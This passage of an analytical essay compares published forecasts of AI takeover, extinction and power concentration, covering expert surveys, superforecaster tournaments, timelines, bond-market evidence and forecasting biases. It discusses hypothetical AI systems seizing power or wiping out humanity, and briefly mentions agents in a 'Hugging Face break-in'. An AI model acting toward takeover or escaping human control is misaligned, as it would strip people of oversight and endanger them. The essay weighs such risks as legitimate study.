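Much lower estimates came from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI expert gave about a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months but hardly changed their estimates.

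In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. That 5% includes disempowerment, so the researchers thought extinction alone was less likely.

### When it might happen

Estimates of timing have shifted quickly this year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Patel's summary of another estimate by Christiano, which is that without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is an estimate of capability, so the chance of an actual takeover by such a system could be lower. If one followed half the time, it would be about 17%.

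Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later, then earlier again. In April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. By that November he said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that, after the research group METR reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027.

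Anthropic has changed its flotation documents to say that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the change in *AI #193*. Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic thinks this is likely. But its managers probably wouldn't have added it if they thought the idea was absurd.

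Larger groups have given later dates. The researchers Grace surveyed put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict how the panel would vote in 2030 on the speed of AI progress. On average they expected 23% of the votes to go to a rapid scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to a slow one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, says progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate sharply by 2030, but gives no probabilities.

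The gap between small groups and large ones may arise partly because people who follow AI research every day see a change sooner. They may also overreact to the latest report. Mowshowitz thinks many have done so this month, though he too sees a real chance of passing the point of no return in 2027.

An early date makes a dominant first mover more plausible only if the leader is far enough ahead. Kokotajlo recently asked about 100 people, roughly 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its AI research would be. Qubit reports that the typical answer was three months, and that people expected the company to give up only one of those months to be safer. The poll was a show of hands at a talk Kokotajlo gave, so it is a very rough guide. The three-month estimate does match the leads in public rankings, and giving up one month would leave the company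 two months to make its systems safe or act against its rivals.

### Which numbers can be compared?

| Who | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | about 23% |
| *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy | Nobody changes course | over 50% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 | No new safeguards | 18% |
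| Saeri and colleagues | The same | Practical safeguards | 11% |
| Christiano and Wiblin | AI takeover | AI built as fast as possible | about 50% |
| Christiano in 2023 | AI takeover | None | 22% |
| AI Futures Project | Extinction from misaligned AI | None reported | 10–30% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | None reported | 10–20% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | None | about 3% |
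| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Grace's survey of researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |

The two tournament rows can be compared directly because both groups answered the same question, and so can the two Delphi rows. The estimates from Hinton and the AI Futures Project concern nearly the same event as the tournament's, but without its deadline. The highest of these two estimates and the tournament's two is almost 80 times the lowest. Slight differences in wording can't explain a gap that large, so these people disagree about how likely the event is.

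The 23% isn't comparable with any other figure in the table. It applies only if people solve alignment, whereas the 50% for an AI takeover describes what happens if they mostly don't, so it would be wrong to add them and get a 73% chance of disaster. Getting a total would require weighting each figure by the chance of its condition. If takeover has a 50% chance and the 23% applies to the remaining half, the chance of one disaster or the other would be about 62% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.23), assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people build it as fast as they can.

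### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a different kind of evidence, because traders lose money when they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that investors who expected either a very good or a very bad outcome soon would save less. An extra dollar in ten years is worth little to you if you will be very rich by then, and nothing if you will be dead. In both cases you would rather spend now, so borrowers would have to offer much higher interest to get your money. The economists found that real interest rates (rates after inflation) tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. Long-term rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

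A simplified version of the argument shows how high rates would have to go. Suppose there is a probability p that a bond's payout will be worthless to its owner by the time it arrives, T years from now, either because the owner is dead or because money hardly matters. To make up for this, the bond has to offer additional interest each year of

−ln(1 − p) ÷ T

If the rate would otherwise be 3%, the results are:

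| Chance that the payout is worthless | Rate on a 10-year bond | Rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 9.9% | 5.3% |

In 2025 the US government paid roughly 2% above inflation on ten-year bonds. If investors saw a 50% chance of upheaval within ten years, the rate without AI would have to be about −5%, which is very hard to believe. A 10% chance would imply a rate without AI of about 1%, which is quite plausible. Bond rates are therefore evidence against the claim that investors expect superintelligence soon. They are little help in judging whether investors give it a modest chance, because nobody knows the rate without AI to within one percentage point.

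The argument also assumes that a typical saver either gets rich or dies. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI while other people get rich has good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Government deficits, central banks and borrowing by AI companies can push rates up even if superintelligence never arrives.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how bond markets reacted to major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Long-term rates fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. On the reasoning above, investors became less convinced that AI would bring either abundance or extinction. The releases may instead have made people more worried about their jobs. There were few releases, and a lot of other news moved bonds in those years.

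Markets could also be wrong, despite the usual reply that anyone who knew better could get rich by betting against long-term bonds. That bet pays off only once other investors change their minds, and a person who expects everyone to die soon after that has little use for the winnings. She could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few banks would make her such a loan.

Even perfectly informed markets could not show who would gain from superintelligence. High interest rates would be consistent with shared abundance, rule by 20 people or human extinction. Share prices are a little more informative because they reflect the profits that investors expect a particular company to keep, but they provide no information about outcomes in which shares stop mattering.

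### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters of AI have been badly wrong in both directions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ many radiologists.

In the 2022 tournament, however, the forecasters greatly underestimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, and it happened in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt the 0.38% estimate for extinction, since people who expect slow progress also tend to expect little danger. But it isn't decisive, because someone can underestimate how fast machines will learn mathematics and still be right that they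 won't kill everyone.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Grace's survey asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when all occupations would become fully automatable. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, although a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job. Some researchers also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment for any reason, and others the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI systems. The medians were 5% and 10%, even though the second outcome is part of the first and so cannot be more likely.

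Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this mistake in 1982, when they asked two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the longer story felt likelier, even though adding a condition can never make an event more likely. *AI 2027* is a very long story of this kind, told month by month, and people who find it gripping should probably lower their estimate of its likelihood for that reason.

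Splitting an outcome into many routes can also inflate the total. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) found that people put the chance that someone had died of natural causes at 58%, but that separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. A forecaster who lists ten ways for a small group to seize power and is unwilling to put any of them below 2% will end up with a total of at least 20%, whatever he believed at the start. This might have inflated the 23% estimate, though listing routes can also remind people of real dangers they had overlooked.

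The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) objects that seemingly precise probabilities distract people from how a catastrophe would happen. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI but have spent years studying exaggerated environmental predictions. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in acted of their own volition, but accept that software can do terrible damage without volition. Their objection applies very well to a bare "10–20%" but much less to the 23%, because nonplus identifies which routes matter, what stands in the way, and which questions would most change the estimate.

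Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their estimates are not fully independent. Most people who publish high estimates know each other's work, and Hinton openly adjusts his figure towards what others think.

The next year will settle less than people on both sides expect. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year while the other gives 5%. They then give 67% and 95% chances that the year will pass without it, so if it does, your trust should move only from 50–50 to about 41–59. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he warns readers to prepare for both a wild 2027 and a mostly normal 2029. If superintelligence did arrive within the year, your trust in the first forecaster should rise to 87%.

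### Outcomes without a serious estimate

Nearly all these numbers are about disasters or dates. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk that people gradually lose their influence "substantial", which could mean 5% or 50%. Their vagueness is partly excusable, because a gradual loss has no obvious moment at which a forecast could be proved right.

The multipolar outcome is in a similar position. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many competing AI systems that check each other. He says he would change his mind if he believed that one model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. He doesn't say how likely such a world is to arise or to last. Subtracting the 23% from 100% would not give the probability of a multipolar world, because the remainder includes outcomes in which a single state dominates everyone else.

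Nobody has put serious probabilities on RAND's eight scenarios either, or on one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Sytsma notes that his percentages are shares of simulations. Schons gives dates for brain emulation but not the chance that it arrives before superintelligent AI. Most arguments for racing depend on how likely a first mover would be to stop its rivals, but there is no good estimate of that likelihood.

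The biggest gap in these estimates concerns ordinary people. Korinek and Suh worked out what would happen to wages under several scenarios, but did not say how likely each one is. Grace's survey comes closest to estimating who benefits. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but the survey did not ask who those outcomes would be good or bad for.
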